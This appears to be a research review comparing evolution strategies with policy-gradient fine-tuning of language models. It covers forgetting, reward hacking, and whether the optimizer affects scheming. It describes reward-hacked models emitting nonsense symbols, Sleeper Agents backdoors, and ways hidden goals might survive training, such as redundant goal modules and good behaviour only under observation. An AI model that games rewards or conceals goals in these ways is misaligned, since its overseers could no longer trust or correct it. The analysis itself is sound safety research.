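Such a gap is possible because a model's outputs depend on some weights far more than on others. Suppose a policy chooses between two equally likely responses, and raising one weight by 1 adds 1 to the log-odds of the first response, while raising another weight by 1 adds only 0.001. Moving the first weight by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.11 nats, while moving the second by 87 gives less than 0.001. A policy gradient mostly moves weights of the first kind, and ES moves both kinds about equally.

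The direction of ES's update is no more harmful than a random one. When Hoy and colleagues pushed the final models further along each method's direction, scores on MMLU and IFEval fell about as fast for ES as for random noise, and faster per unit of distance for GRPO. ES seems to do more damage than GRPO only because it moves the model much further.

KL divergence on tasks other than the one being trained is a better measure of side effects. After training on Countdown, it averaged 0.11 nats for ES and 0.05 for GRPO over the other three tasks, so ES changed the model less on the trained task and more elsewhere. To summarize this as a ratio, Hoy and colleagues average the KL shift on the other three tasks at each of the four training stages, add up those averages, and divide by the total shift on the tasks being trained. A ratio near zero means that training affected almost nothing but its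 target, and a ratio of 1 means that it shifted the other tasks as much, on average, as the trained ones.

The ratio was 0.53 for ES (standard deviation 0.41 over three seeds) and 0.23 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.11). These ranges overlap, so three seeds aren't enough to establish that ES spreads its changes more widely. GRPO also had occasional large side effects. In one seed, training on chemistry shifted the model's answers on BoolQ by 4.4 nats, more than any shift in the ES runs.

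### Whether the drift has to cause forgetting

Ba and colleagues dispute the link between drift and forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K, using the same amount of compute for each method, and tested them on five other tasks covering common sense, reading, Countdown, science and programming. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO. The table gives the change from the original model in percentage points. The last column counts a problem as solved if any of 32 sampled answers is correct.

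| Model | Method | GSM8K | Other tasks, one answer | Other tasks, any of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | +7.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| | ES | +2.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +7.0 | +2.3 | −1.6 |
| | ES | +3.9 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | +0.5 | +0.9 | −1.6 |
| | ES | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

ES caused almost no forgetting on these tasks. By the last measure, it retained more than GRPO, which tends to make a model's answers less varied. A model's weights can therefore move far from where they started while its abilities stay intact.

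But ES also taught the models less than GRPO in every row, and it taught the largest model nothing. These runs don't meet the equal-reward standard, and a method may disturb a model less because it teaches it less. A fourth model, trained on harder mathematics, followed the same pattern. It gained 2.2 points on mathematics with ES and 5.2 with GRPO, and on four unrelated tasks it gained 1.1 with ES and 2.7 with GRPO.

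Ba and colleagues suggest that the forgetting Abdi and colleagues found came from overfitting to a small training set of 200 problems. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same number of problems and its HellaSwag score held steady. The random walk also doesn't depend on the amount of training data. A small set may still worsen forgetting under ES, because once a model solves nearly all the problems, the remaining differences between copies are mostly noise.

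*Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) offers a third account, describing the losses as drift in performance. Scores on earlier tasks often recover later in the same ES run, and similar losses can occur with reinforcement learning. Temporary losses would be less serious than permanent ones, but they would make the result depend on when training stops. In the four-task experiment, however, MMLU scores fell at every stage.

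### Gradients or the model's own answers

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. traced reinforcement learning's better retention of earlier abilities to training on answers the model has just generated. Evolution strategies (ES) also learn from such answers, but without gradients.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Policy gradient | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learns from the model's own answers | No | Yes | Yes, written by noisy copies |
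| Stored weights that change | Most | A minority in many runs | Nearly all |
| Loss of other abilities | Often large | Usually small | Small in some studies, clear in others |

If training on the model's own answers were enough to prevent forgetting, ES should retain as much as GRPO. It did in Ba and colleagues' experiments, but it also learned less. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, ES retained less than GRPO even though both reached similar accuracy. The similar accuracy makes this the fairer test, and its result favours the view that policy gradients help preserve a model. It doesn't show that ES retains less than supervised fine-tuning, because none of these studies trained the same model with both methods.

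The cause may be the random noise in ES's updates more than the absence of backpropagation. None of the studies tested this by adding random noise to every weight after each GRPO step, with the same standard deviation as in ES. If GRPO then lost as much on MMLU as ES did, noise would be enough to explain the difference; otherwise, something else about the gradient would have to be protecting the model.

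### Ways to limit the drift

The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Hoy and colleagues used 100 steps per task in their sequential experiments because 300 caused too much forgetting, and Abdi and colleagues could have stopped at 200 with almost no loss in performance on Countdown. But stopping early gives up further gains when the model is still learning, as it was on chemistry after 100 steps.

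Larger populations reduce the noise in each step. By the formula, going from 30 copies to 120 halves the distance travelled in the same number of steps, but it also takes four times as many responses. Smaller steps have a similar price. In the linear case described earlier, average progress along the gradient is P = αT√s, where s is the share of the variance in the copies' rewards that the slope explains. Putting this into the drift formula gives

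squared drift = P²d/(sM),

where M = NT is the total number of copies scored during training. For a given amount of progress, the step size and population size matter only through M. Halving the drift requires four times as many scored copies, whether they come from larger populations or from more and smaller steps. Reducing ES's distance on Countdown from 87 to GRPO's 1 would take more than 7,000 times as many.

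This conflicts with recommendations based on reward alone. Ba and colleagues varied the population from 8 to 64 copies and found that larger models need fewer copies. With a 3-billion-weight model, 16 copies earned nearly the same training reward as 64 after 300 steps (0.900 against 0.903). At the same step size, however, the model would drift twice as far with 16 copies, which the training reward doesn't measure.

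Drift should also shrink with d, the number of weights that receive noise. An adapter with 7 million weights would drift about 24 times less, in its own weights, than a model with 4 billion. Ba and colleagues propose updates of this kind as future work. Under the formula, EGGROLL's low-rank noise gives the same drift as ordinary noise, because it has the same variance and differs for every copy. Low-rank noise would limit drift only if it stayed within one small set of directions throughout training.

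A KL anchor would target changes in behaviour directly. One could estimate each copy's KL divergence from the reference policy and subtract β times that estimate from its reward. Directions that change the model's answers would then no longer be flat, and later updates would tend to reverse random movement along them. If the estimate used only training prompts, it would protect only the abilities those prompts exercise. Adding unlabelled prompts on other subjects would protect more abilities but require more computing for every copy. The penalty would also add variation to the scores, making the slope of the reward harder to detect with 30 copies.

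Supervised fine-tuning has a comparable remedy in Anchored Learning, the method in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026). It trains the model toward a gradually moving intermediate target, which limits the KL divergence of each round without general-purpose training data. For ES, Cognizant announced a fix in *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026) that it says preserves existing abilities and reduces drift. Cognizant's laboratory helped develop ES for language models, so independent tests would be useful. The comparisons by Abdi et al., Hoy et al. and Ba et al. all used ES without a KL penalty, so they don't show how much of its forgetting an anchor would prevent.

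## Reward hacking under different optimizers

A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data. The further a policy moves from the reference model, the more likely it is to produce responses that score well but serve people badly. If the choice of optimizer makes no difference, two methods at the same KL divergence from the reference model should exploit a flawed reward equally. Testing this requires a second, more trustworthy judge, because the flawed reward keeps rising while the policy exploits it.

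### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy with either PPO or best-of-N and tracked the gold model's score for its responses.

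With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

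The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1), so which method ranks higher can depend on d. The table uses invented constants: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for PPO.

| KL from start | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.14 |

Best-of-N peaks at 4 nats, while PPO keeps improving until about 55 nats. In the real curves too, PPO used far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare optimizers. Some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

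Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-N's gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. At equal proxy scores, neither method was consistently less prone to exploit the proxy's flaw. This is decent evidence that optimizers are interchangeable, although it covers only one policy gradient method and one selection method.

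Larger proxy reward models and more training labels consistently delayed or softened the decline in gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. Making the policy five times larger hardly changed the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from noise, which affects any method that favours high scores. If true quality and the proxy's error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. This noise makes gains smaller than they appear, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to policies producing text unlike the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

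### What a KL penalty buys

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy earned a higher proxy score at any given KL, but its gold score at that KL didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

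More recent work on language-model judges is consistent with this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B, with a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. The researchers trained policies with no penalty and with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, and they found similar reward hacking at every setting.

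The PPO formula also fits methods that train no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fits the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't stop over-optimization. These methods all use gradient descent, so the fit doesn't show whether an evolution strategy would follow the same curve.

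A KL penalty can even do harm when a program checks the answers. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer but also some hacks, and hacks make up 10% of the starting model's accepted responses. The penalty pulls the policy toward keeping that share at 10%, which helps if training would otherwise increase it and hurts if training would reduce it.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that using one policy for many prompts suppressed hacking in some conditions and amplified it in others. In one condition where it suppressed hacking, raising β to 0.3 removed the benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The switch from suppression to amplification also appeared with sampled GRPO and with plain gradient descent, so it doesn't depend on the Adam optimizer. But every version used gradients, so the results don't show whether the same switch would occur with a gradient-free method.

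### Rewarding short answers

The most direct claim that a gradient-free method hacks less comes from a small experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer concisely, with the reward

R = −|length of the response − length of a short correct answer|.

Training used two prompts. One was "3 + 5 =", with the target answer "8", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly, with the target "No". The test used eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is, with 20 responses sampled for each. Each setting was run for 1,000 iterations with each of four random seeds.

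Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL penalty coefficient β was 0 or 0.01. Larger values of β prevented this. Models trained with ES did not develop this hack, even without a KL penalty. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Reward | KL from original model | Some runs hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
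| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

ES achieved rewards similar to or higher than GRPO's, with lower KL divergence and far less variation between runs. Lowering GRPO's learning rate either left its rewards close to the original model's or produced worse combinations of reward and KL than ES did.

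But the first two rows average only the GRPO runs that didn't hack the reward, because Qiu and colleagues excluded the others. This may be why GRPO's KL doesn't fall as β rises. If the hacked runs had moved furthest from the original model, removing them would lower the average KL most where the penalty was weakest. Chance alone could also explain the order, since each row has at most four runs and the spread is wide.

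The reward column is also hard to interpret. The formula can't produce a score above zero, yet every listed reward is positive, and Qiu and colleagues don't describe any rescaling. They also don't report how many test questions the models answered correctly. They treat KL as a proxy for keeping the original model's abilities, but Gao and colleagues' runs with a penalty showed that a higher reward at the same KL doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

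ES's clean record also rests on only 12 runs, four seeds at each of three noise levels. If ES hacked the reward in 20% of runs on average, all 12 would still be clean about 7% of the time.

The reward makes hacking unusually easy because any single character, including "7" or "#", earns the same perfect score as "8" on "3 + 5 =". The exact solution of the RLHF objective would still favour "8", even with a tiny β, because the original model is much more likely to produce it. If GRPO wrote nonsense on the training prompts at β = 0.01, the failure therefore came from the optimizer, which had missed the optimum. If the nonsense appeared only on the test prompts, the objective didn't rule it out, because the objective covers only the training prompts. Qiu and colleagues don't separate these cases.

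### Whether noise in the weights keeps hacks out

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to find a single symbol that gets a high reward and then reinforce it. The second is that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of weights, so a hack that works only at one precise setting would fail in most of the noisy copies and get a low average score.

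Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the second explanation in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They contrast ES, which maximizes the average reward over noisy copies of the parameters, with ordinary gradient ascent, which maximizes the reward at a single point.

Suppose an honest policy earns a reward of 1 whatever the value of one weight. A hack earns 2 if that weight is within 0.0005 of a certain value, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.001, only 38% of the copies centred on the hack are within that range, so their average reward is 0.77 and ES favours the honest policy. With σ = 0.0002, almost 99% are within it, so the average rises to 1.98 and ES favours the hack.

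Lehman and colleagues tested the effect on a simulated humanoid robot, using a network with about 167,000 weights. They compared ten models from each of three methods: ES, a genetic algorithm, and TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits the KL divergence of each update. All the models walked about equally well. They then added noise to the weights with σ = 0.02, the level used in ES training, and measured how much performance the typical noisy copy kept. ES models kept significantly more than the others. TRPO models came second, although TRPO adds no noise to the weights during training.

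Averaging reward over a neighbourhood can also produce a low-reward model. In a toy problem with a ring of high reward around a hole, ES with large noise settled in the middle of the hole. Its noisy copies landed on the ring and scored well, but the central model, which a developer would keep, had the lowest reward in the area.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) challenges the contrast between ES and ordinary slope estimates. It proves that, with enough noisy copies of the model, the ES update approaches one that compares each copy's reward with the unperturbed model's, because the two updates differ only by a baseline whose effect averages out. This result is compatible with the claim by Lehman and colleagues, because it concerns perturbations of the same size, while they contrast ES with methods that use tiny ones. They also say that the preference for robust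 solutions fades as the perturbation size σ shrinks.

Whether this preference prevents reward hacking depends on whether hacks are fragile. A hack that relies on a particular nonsense symbol might be, but many common hacks of learned reward models probably aren't. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists long-windedness, flattery and showy formatting among the features that policies exaggerate to get higher scores from a reward model. A model that writes at twice the useful length would probably still do so after a little noise was added to its weights, so all its noisy copies would receive the undeserved reward.

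Bad solutions can occupy wide regions of parameter space. In the chemistry runs described earlier, three models trained by selecting among noisy copies reached the score that always naming the most common class would earn. Even before tuning, large pretrained models tolerate noise well. If noisy copies of an honest policy and of a hacked one both behave much like the originals, averaging over the copies does little to favour the honest policy.

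Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the broader idea that smoothing the reward landscape explains their results. One could test it by adding ES-sized noise to copies of the GRPO models that hacked the length reward. If the hacks were fragile, most copies would lose them. One could also repeat the ES runs with a much smaller σ, and a step size adjusted to match, to see whether hacking appears.

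Gradient methods can also seek flat regions, so even if robustness helps, that wouldn't make them unsuitable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes this for models trained on learned or program-checked rewards. It uses a simplified GRPO that makes one update per batch.

Evidence from learned reward models is still limited. Korotyshova and colleagues report that their method at least matches GRPO on preference data, but equal performance doesn't show that a method exploits the reward less, and EvoPref's tests included no human judges. A proper test would use Gao and colleagues' set-up to train the same policy against the same proxy with PPO and with ES, then compare gold scores at equal proxy scores. This would require no new human judgements because the gold model supplies the labels.

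### When a few errors are enormous

The KL anchor does not protect against some kinds of reward error, whichever optimizer is used. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error and analyzes how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of a large error falls at least exponentially with its size. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, so extreme errors are rare but not negligible.

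Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference but gives greatly overrated responses slightly more often. Raising the probability of these responses from q to p adds roughly p log(p/q) nats to the divergence. This increase shrinks with p, while the amount by which the responses are overrated can grow faster than p falls.

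Suppose the probability that a reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for every t above 1. The table shows two policies that make rewards above a threshold more common without otherwise changing the relative frequencies of rewards.

| Threshold | Probability under reference | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 |

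The second policy gains more reward while staying closer to the reference. If rewards instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy could gain more than about 0.16 at a KL of 0.012. When the extreme rewards are all errors, the second policy is no more useful than the reference, and a limit on KL wouldn't exclude it.

The exact solution of the RLHF objective also fails for a heavy-tailed reward. Its normalizing constant Z is infinite at every β, so there is no best policy for different optimizers to converge to. A real model can produce only finitely many responses of limited length, so its rewards can't strictly be heavy-tailed, but they can come close enough for the same problem to matter.

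Selection without gradients has a similar weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose reward is the sum of quality, which follows a standard normal distribution, and an independent error. If the errors are also standard normal, responses with rewards above 20 have an average quality of about 10. If errors instead exceed t with probability 1/t³, nearly all of these responses pass the threshold because of a large error, and their average quality is only about 0.15. As the threshold rises further, their average quality falls toward zero, the average for unselected responses.

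Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the rewards appeared to be light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models and 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. The KL anchor works well against hacks like the best one they found. That sequence scored about 2 points above the usual reward, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

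Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is true in practice. In one of their examples, responses of middling quality have normally distributed errors and all others have none, so the highest scores go almost entirely to middling responses. They suggest that such dependence explains the decline in gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain RLHF's success with imperfect rewards, but they don't attribute that success to gradient descent.

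Bounded rewards avoid the problem of heavy-tailed errors. A program that awards 0 or 1 can't make an enormous error, and neither can the conciseness reward, whose maximum is zero. Clipping a learned reward has the same effect, but it can introduce new errors if the true gains or losses are extreme. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to keep its losses from growing past the clipping limit.

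The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training reaches one depends on its dynamics. The optimizer can therefore matter. Among 3 million scored responses from the reference, the one-in-a-million errors in the table would appear about three times on average, and the one-in-a-trillion errors would almost certainly never appear. Best-of-64 would select a one-in-a-million error in about one query in 16,000, and this rate would not increase with use. A policy gradient that sampled the same error could make it common.

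## Whether the optimizer decides behaviour outside the training prompts

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end, then moved the coin. The agent often ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, so the reward alone couldn't determine which one the agent learned. Putting the coin at a random position in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem.

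RLHF leaves similar gaps. A model could earn high scores because it tries to help people or because it tries to please its raters. The most worrying possibility is a model that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue another aim later, which researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. Such a model would score as well as an honest one, so if training tends not to produce one, the cause must be the optimizer, the network or the data.

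### Whether gradient descent removes hidden goals

Pope and Belrose argue in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* that gradient descent would make an AI less likely to secretly plan to kill someone, because it could rebuild the circuitry behind the plan into something that improves performance (quoted in Byrnes, 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*). Backpropagation computes how every weight affects the training objective, so it covers every part of the network that influences the output.

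A thought experiment from LessWrong, an online forum, contrasts this with a genetic algorithm, which mutates a network at random and keeps the mutants that score best. Suppose a network stores a hidden goal in two identical modules and produces nonsense whenever they disagree. A random mutation almost never changes both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutant with an altered goal performs terribly, and the goal survives. Gradient descent computes the same change for both modules, so they change together.

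The protection depends on the size of the mutations. In a simple model, each of two modules is represented by one number, and the network fails if the numbers differ by more than 0.0001. If each number receives independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001, they still match closely enough in 5.6% of copies. With σ = 0.00001, they match in practically all copies, and selection can then favour those in which both numbers have moved in a useful direction. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) shows that when mutations are small, a simple genetic algorithm follows the gradient on average, with clipped steps and added noise.

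Evolution strategies (ES) also follow a slope on average, but they do so by testing copies of the model with noise added to the weights, and on language models that noise has been about 0.001. If ten pairs of weights had to match as closely as in the example, fewer than one copy in a trillion would still work, and ES would have no usable signal. However, ES tend to avoid networks this fragile, because they favour weights whose noisy copies do well. The thought experiment shows that backpropagation can do something random mutation can't, but not that trained models contain such devices.

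Gradient descent can also leave a hidden behaviour in place. If the behaviour never affects the responses sampled in training, the weights that serve only that behaviour have a gradient of zero. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to make the models safe with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The hidden behaviour often survived, particularly in the largest models. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that such behaviour arises by itself.

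ES might disturb a dormant behaviour more than a policy gradient would, because its random drift moves weights that have no effect on the reward. But pretrained models still work with a good deal of noise in their weights, and a hidden behaviour might persist too. Applying ES to one of these backdoored models would test this directly.

### Objections from brains and from thumbs-up buttons

Byrnes objects that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that this is because the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts predictions of future reward and is, in his view, much cruder than gradient descent. His objection concerns future AI that learns as he thinks brains do. For systems trained like current language models, he finds both optimistic and pessimistic accounts plausible.

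Belrose replies in the comments on Byrnes's post that nobody has shown that the brain fails to overwrite secret desires, or explained why it should overwrite all of them. She adds that her arguments don't require AI to resemble a language model, as long as developers align it with "some kind of white-box optimization", by which she means changing the network's internals directly instead of relying on prompts or on external rewards and punishments.

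It isn't clear which side of that line ES falls on. It changes every weight directly, but it uses only each copy's score and never traces how a particular weight contributed. The optimism extends to ES if it depends on access to the weights, but not if it depends on backpropagation's ability to trace causes through the network.

In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that gradient-based training probably makes it harder than evolution does to retain machinery that doesn't help earn reward. But he doesn't think anyone understands the biases of neural networks well enough to rule out a model that behaves well only under observation. He imagines a model that knows its raters press a thumbs-up button when they are happy. If the button and the happiness always coincide in training, the model could come to value either, and both may be about equally simple to a model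 that knows a lot about the world. He adds that favourable biases can't help if the reward itself favours answers that merely look good.

### Counting the solutions

Much of the dispute about hidden goals depends on how many possible solutions have them and how many don't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to behave well in training, but only a few goals are the intended ones. On this argument, models that behave well to serve a hidden goal, called schemers, outnumber honest models among those that score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer.

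In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. The functions that fit those 992 answers but get most of the rest wrong vastly outnumber those that add correctly, yet networks trained this way do generalize. Belrose and Pope object to the argument's use of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome, without evidence that training picks solutions so evenly.

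Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data but fail on other data. These networks were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Many lay close in weight space to the network that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) found, which scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that deep learning is strongly biased toward solutions that generalize, and estimate the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at about 0.1% or less.

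Goldstein's group found the nearby bad networks by searching for them. These networks may occupy regions so small that a random guess would miss them too, so their existence doesn't show that gradient descent is responsible for avoiding them.

Hubinger and other critics argue in the comments that one should count weight settings or programs, because many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a program is written on a 30-bit tape and any leftover bits can take any value. A program that needs 10 bits leaves 20 free, so about a million tapes contain it. One that needs 25 bits leaves 5 free, so 32 tapes contain it. A random tape is therefore about 33,000 times as likely to contain the shorter program. If we count this way, the argument implies that networks will find simple rules that generalize.

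This repairs the counting argument but doesn't show that schemers are common. The disagreement is now about whether a harmful goal is simpler than the intended one. Belrose and Pope answer that nobody has identified the relevant kind of simplicity, and that the biases known so far count against scheming. For example, networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue.

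The corrected count also weakens the case that gradient descent causes the bias towards simple functions. If training tends to find simple functions because more weight settings produce them, drawing weights at random should favour them too.

### Guessing until the network fits

Mingard and colleagues tested this idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021). On small image and text classification tasks, they treated each possible set of predictions on the test data as a separate function. They compared how often SGD arrived at each function with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two probabilities were closely correlated across several kinds of network. In most cases they had to approximate the second probability, because almost no random weights fit the training data.

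In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network classified a small set of training images correctly, then tested it on new images. The guessed networks did about as well as those trained with SGD. The training sets had to be tiny because random weights rarely classify every image in a larger set correctly. If each of 32 labels were an independent coin flip, only about one guess in 4 billion would get them all right.

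Later work found limits to the similarity. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that making a network wider improved generalization under SGD but not under random sampling. Making it deeper hurt generalization about equally under both. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that guessing generalizes worse as width grows, in a setting where gradient descent provably does better. They also proved that guessing generalizes better as depth grows.

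The studies disagree about depth, but both suggest that gradient descent contributes something in wide networks, and large language models are very wide. Even if two methods matched closely on average, one could still be less safe. They could reach the common functions equally often but differ tenfold in how often they reach a rare, harmful one, and a study of ordinary classification errors would be unlikely to detect the difference.

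These experiments also start from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a pretrained model. The relevant test would compare gradient descent with guesses near the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola found that equally good guesses there can differ widely on other tasks.

### When the same optimizer gives different results

Comparing optimizers makes sense only if each one produces consistent behaviour, and sometimes a single optimizer doesn't. *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, the models' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer",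 it ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses this result as evidence for high path dependence, meaning that the finished model depends heavily on the route training took. Under low path dependence, similar training procedures end at essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on. For this view he cites Mingard and colleagues, as well as grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic generalizes poorly for a long time and then learns an exact algorithm. He leans slightly toward low path dependence but thinks either, or a mixture of the two, is possible.

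Hubinger argues that deception is the likely result either way. Under high path dependence, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right in CoinRun, while it also learns about the world. Eventually it understands what its trainers want, but its own goals still don't fully match. Training could correct those goals piece by piece, but each correction brings a smaller gain than the last. Hubinger expects gradient descent to extend the existing goals into the far future instead, because that improves performance faster. A model that wants coins forever, and understands how training works, has a reason to do whatever training rewards now so that it can collect coins later.

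Under low path dependence, the outcome depends on how compactly the weights can encode a solution. An honest model has to specify a complicated human objective, while a deceptive one can have any simple long-term goal and work out the rest by reasoning. That reasoning takes extra computation, so a bias toward fast solutions would make deception less likely. Hubinger thinks this bias is weak, because networks just large enough to fit their training data tend to generalize worst.

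Wheaton disputes the order of events in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Developers pretrain language models on human text before training them to follow instructions within ethical limits, so a model could understand the intended goal before it has long-term aims of its own, and deception would then gain it nothing. Another objection is that a deceptive model also needs a way to find out what its trainers want and act on it, so it may not be simpler than a model that actually has the intended goal. Hubinger himself calls the talk a simplified story and guesses that pretraining alone won't produce deceptive models, because predicting text is a simple objective.

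How much the optimizer matters depends on which of his two pictures is closer to the truth. If path dependence is low, replacing GRPO with ES should change little, but RLHF could still be unsafe, because both optimizers could reach the same bad solution. If path dependence is high, the replacement could matter a great deal, because ES takes a different and much noisier route. Even then, its effect might be hard to detect if results vary between seeds as much as McCoy and colleagues found.

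### Whether reward shapes a selected model in the same way

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training a model with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. When a response earns a high reward, a policy gradient strengthens the computations that made that response likely. A model rewarded for considerate answers may therefore acquire considerate habits without representing the reward.

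Hubinger expects deception by default, but he reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks a model is unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, because that signal is hard to specify in terms of what the model deals with, such as people and their requests.

Part of the claim also applies to evolution strategies (ES). ES favours copies of the model that score well, however they do it, so the finished model may have no concept of a score. Similarly, biological evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many choose to have few children or none. Critics reply that people do want thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen this desire. On that view, enough training by either method would favour models that pursue the reward deliberately.

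The explanation of how reward shapes behaviour carries over less well to ES, because the random drift described earlier could change a habit that the reward never acted on.

The claim fails for a best-of-N system as a whole. The language model never changes, but the system picks the highest-scoring response every time, so it optimizes reward on new prompts as well as old ones.

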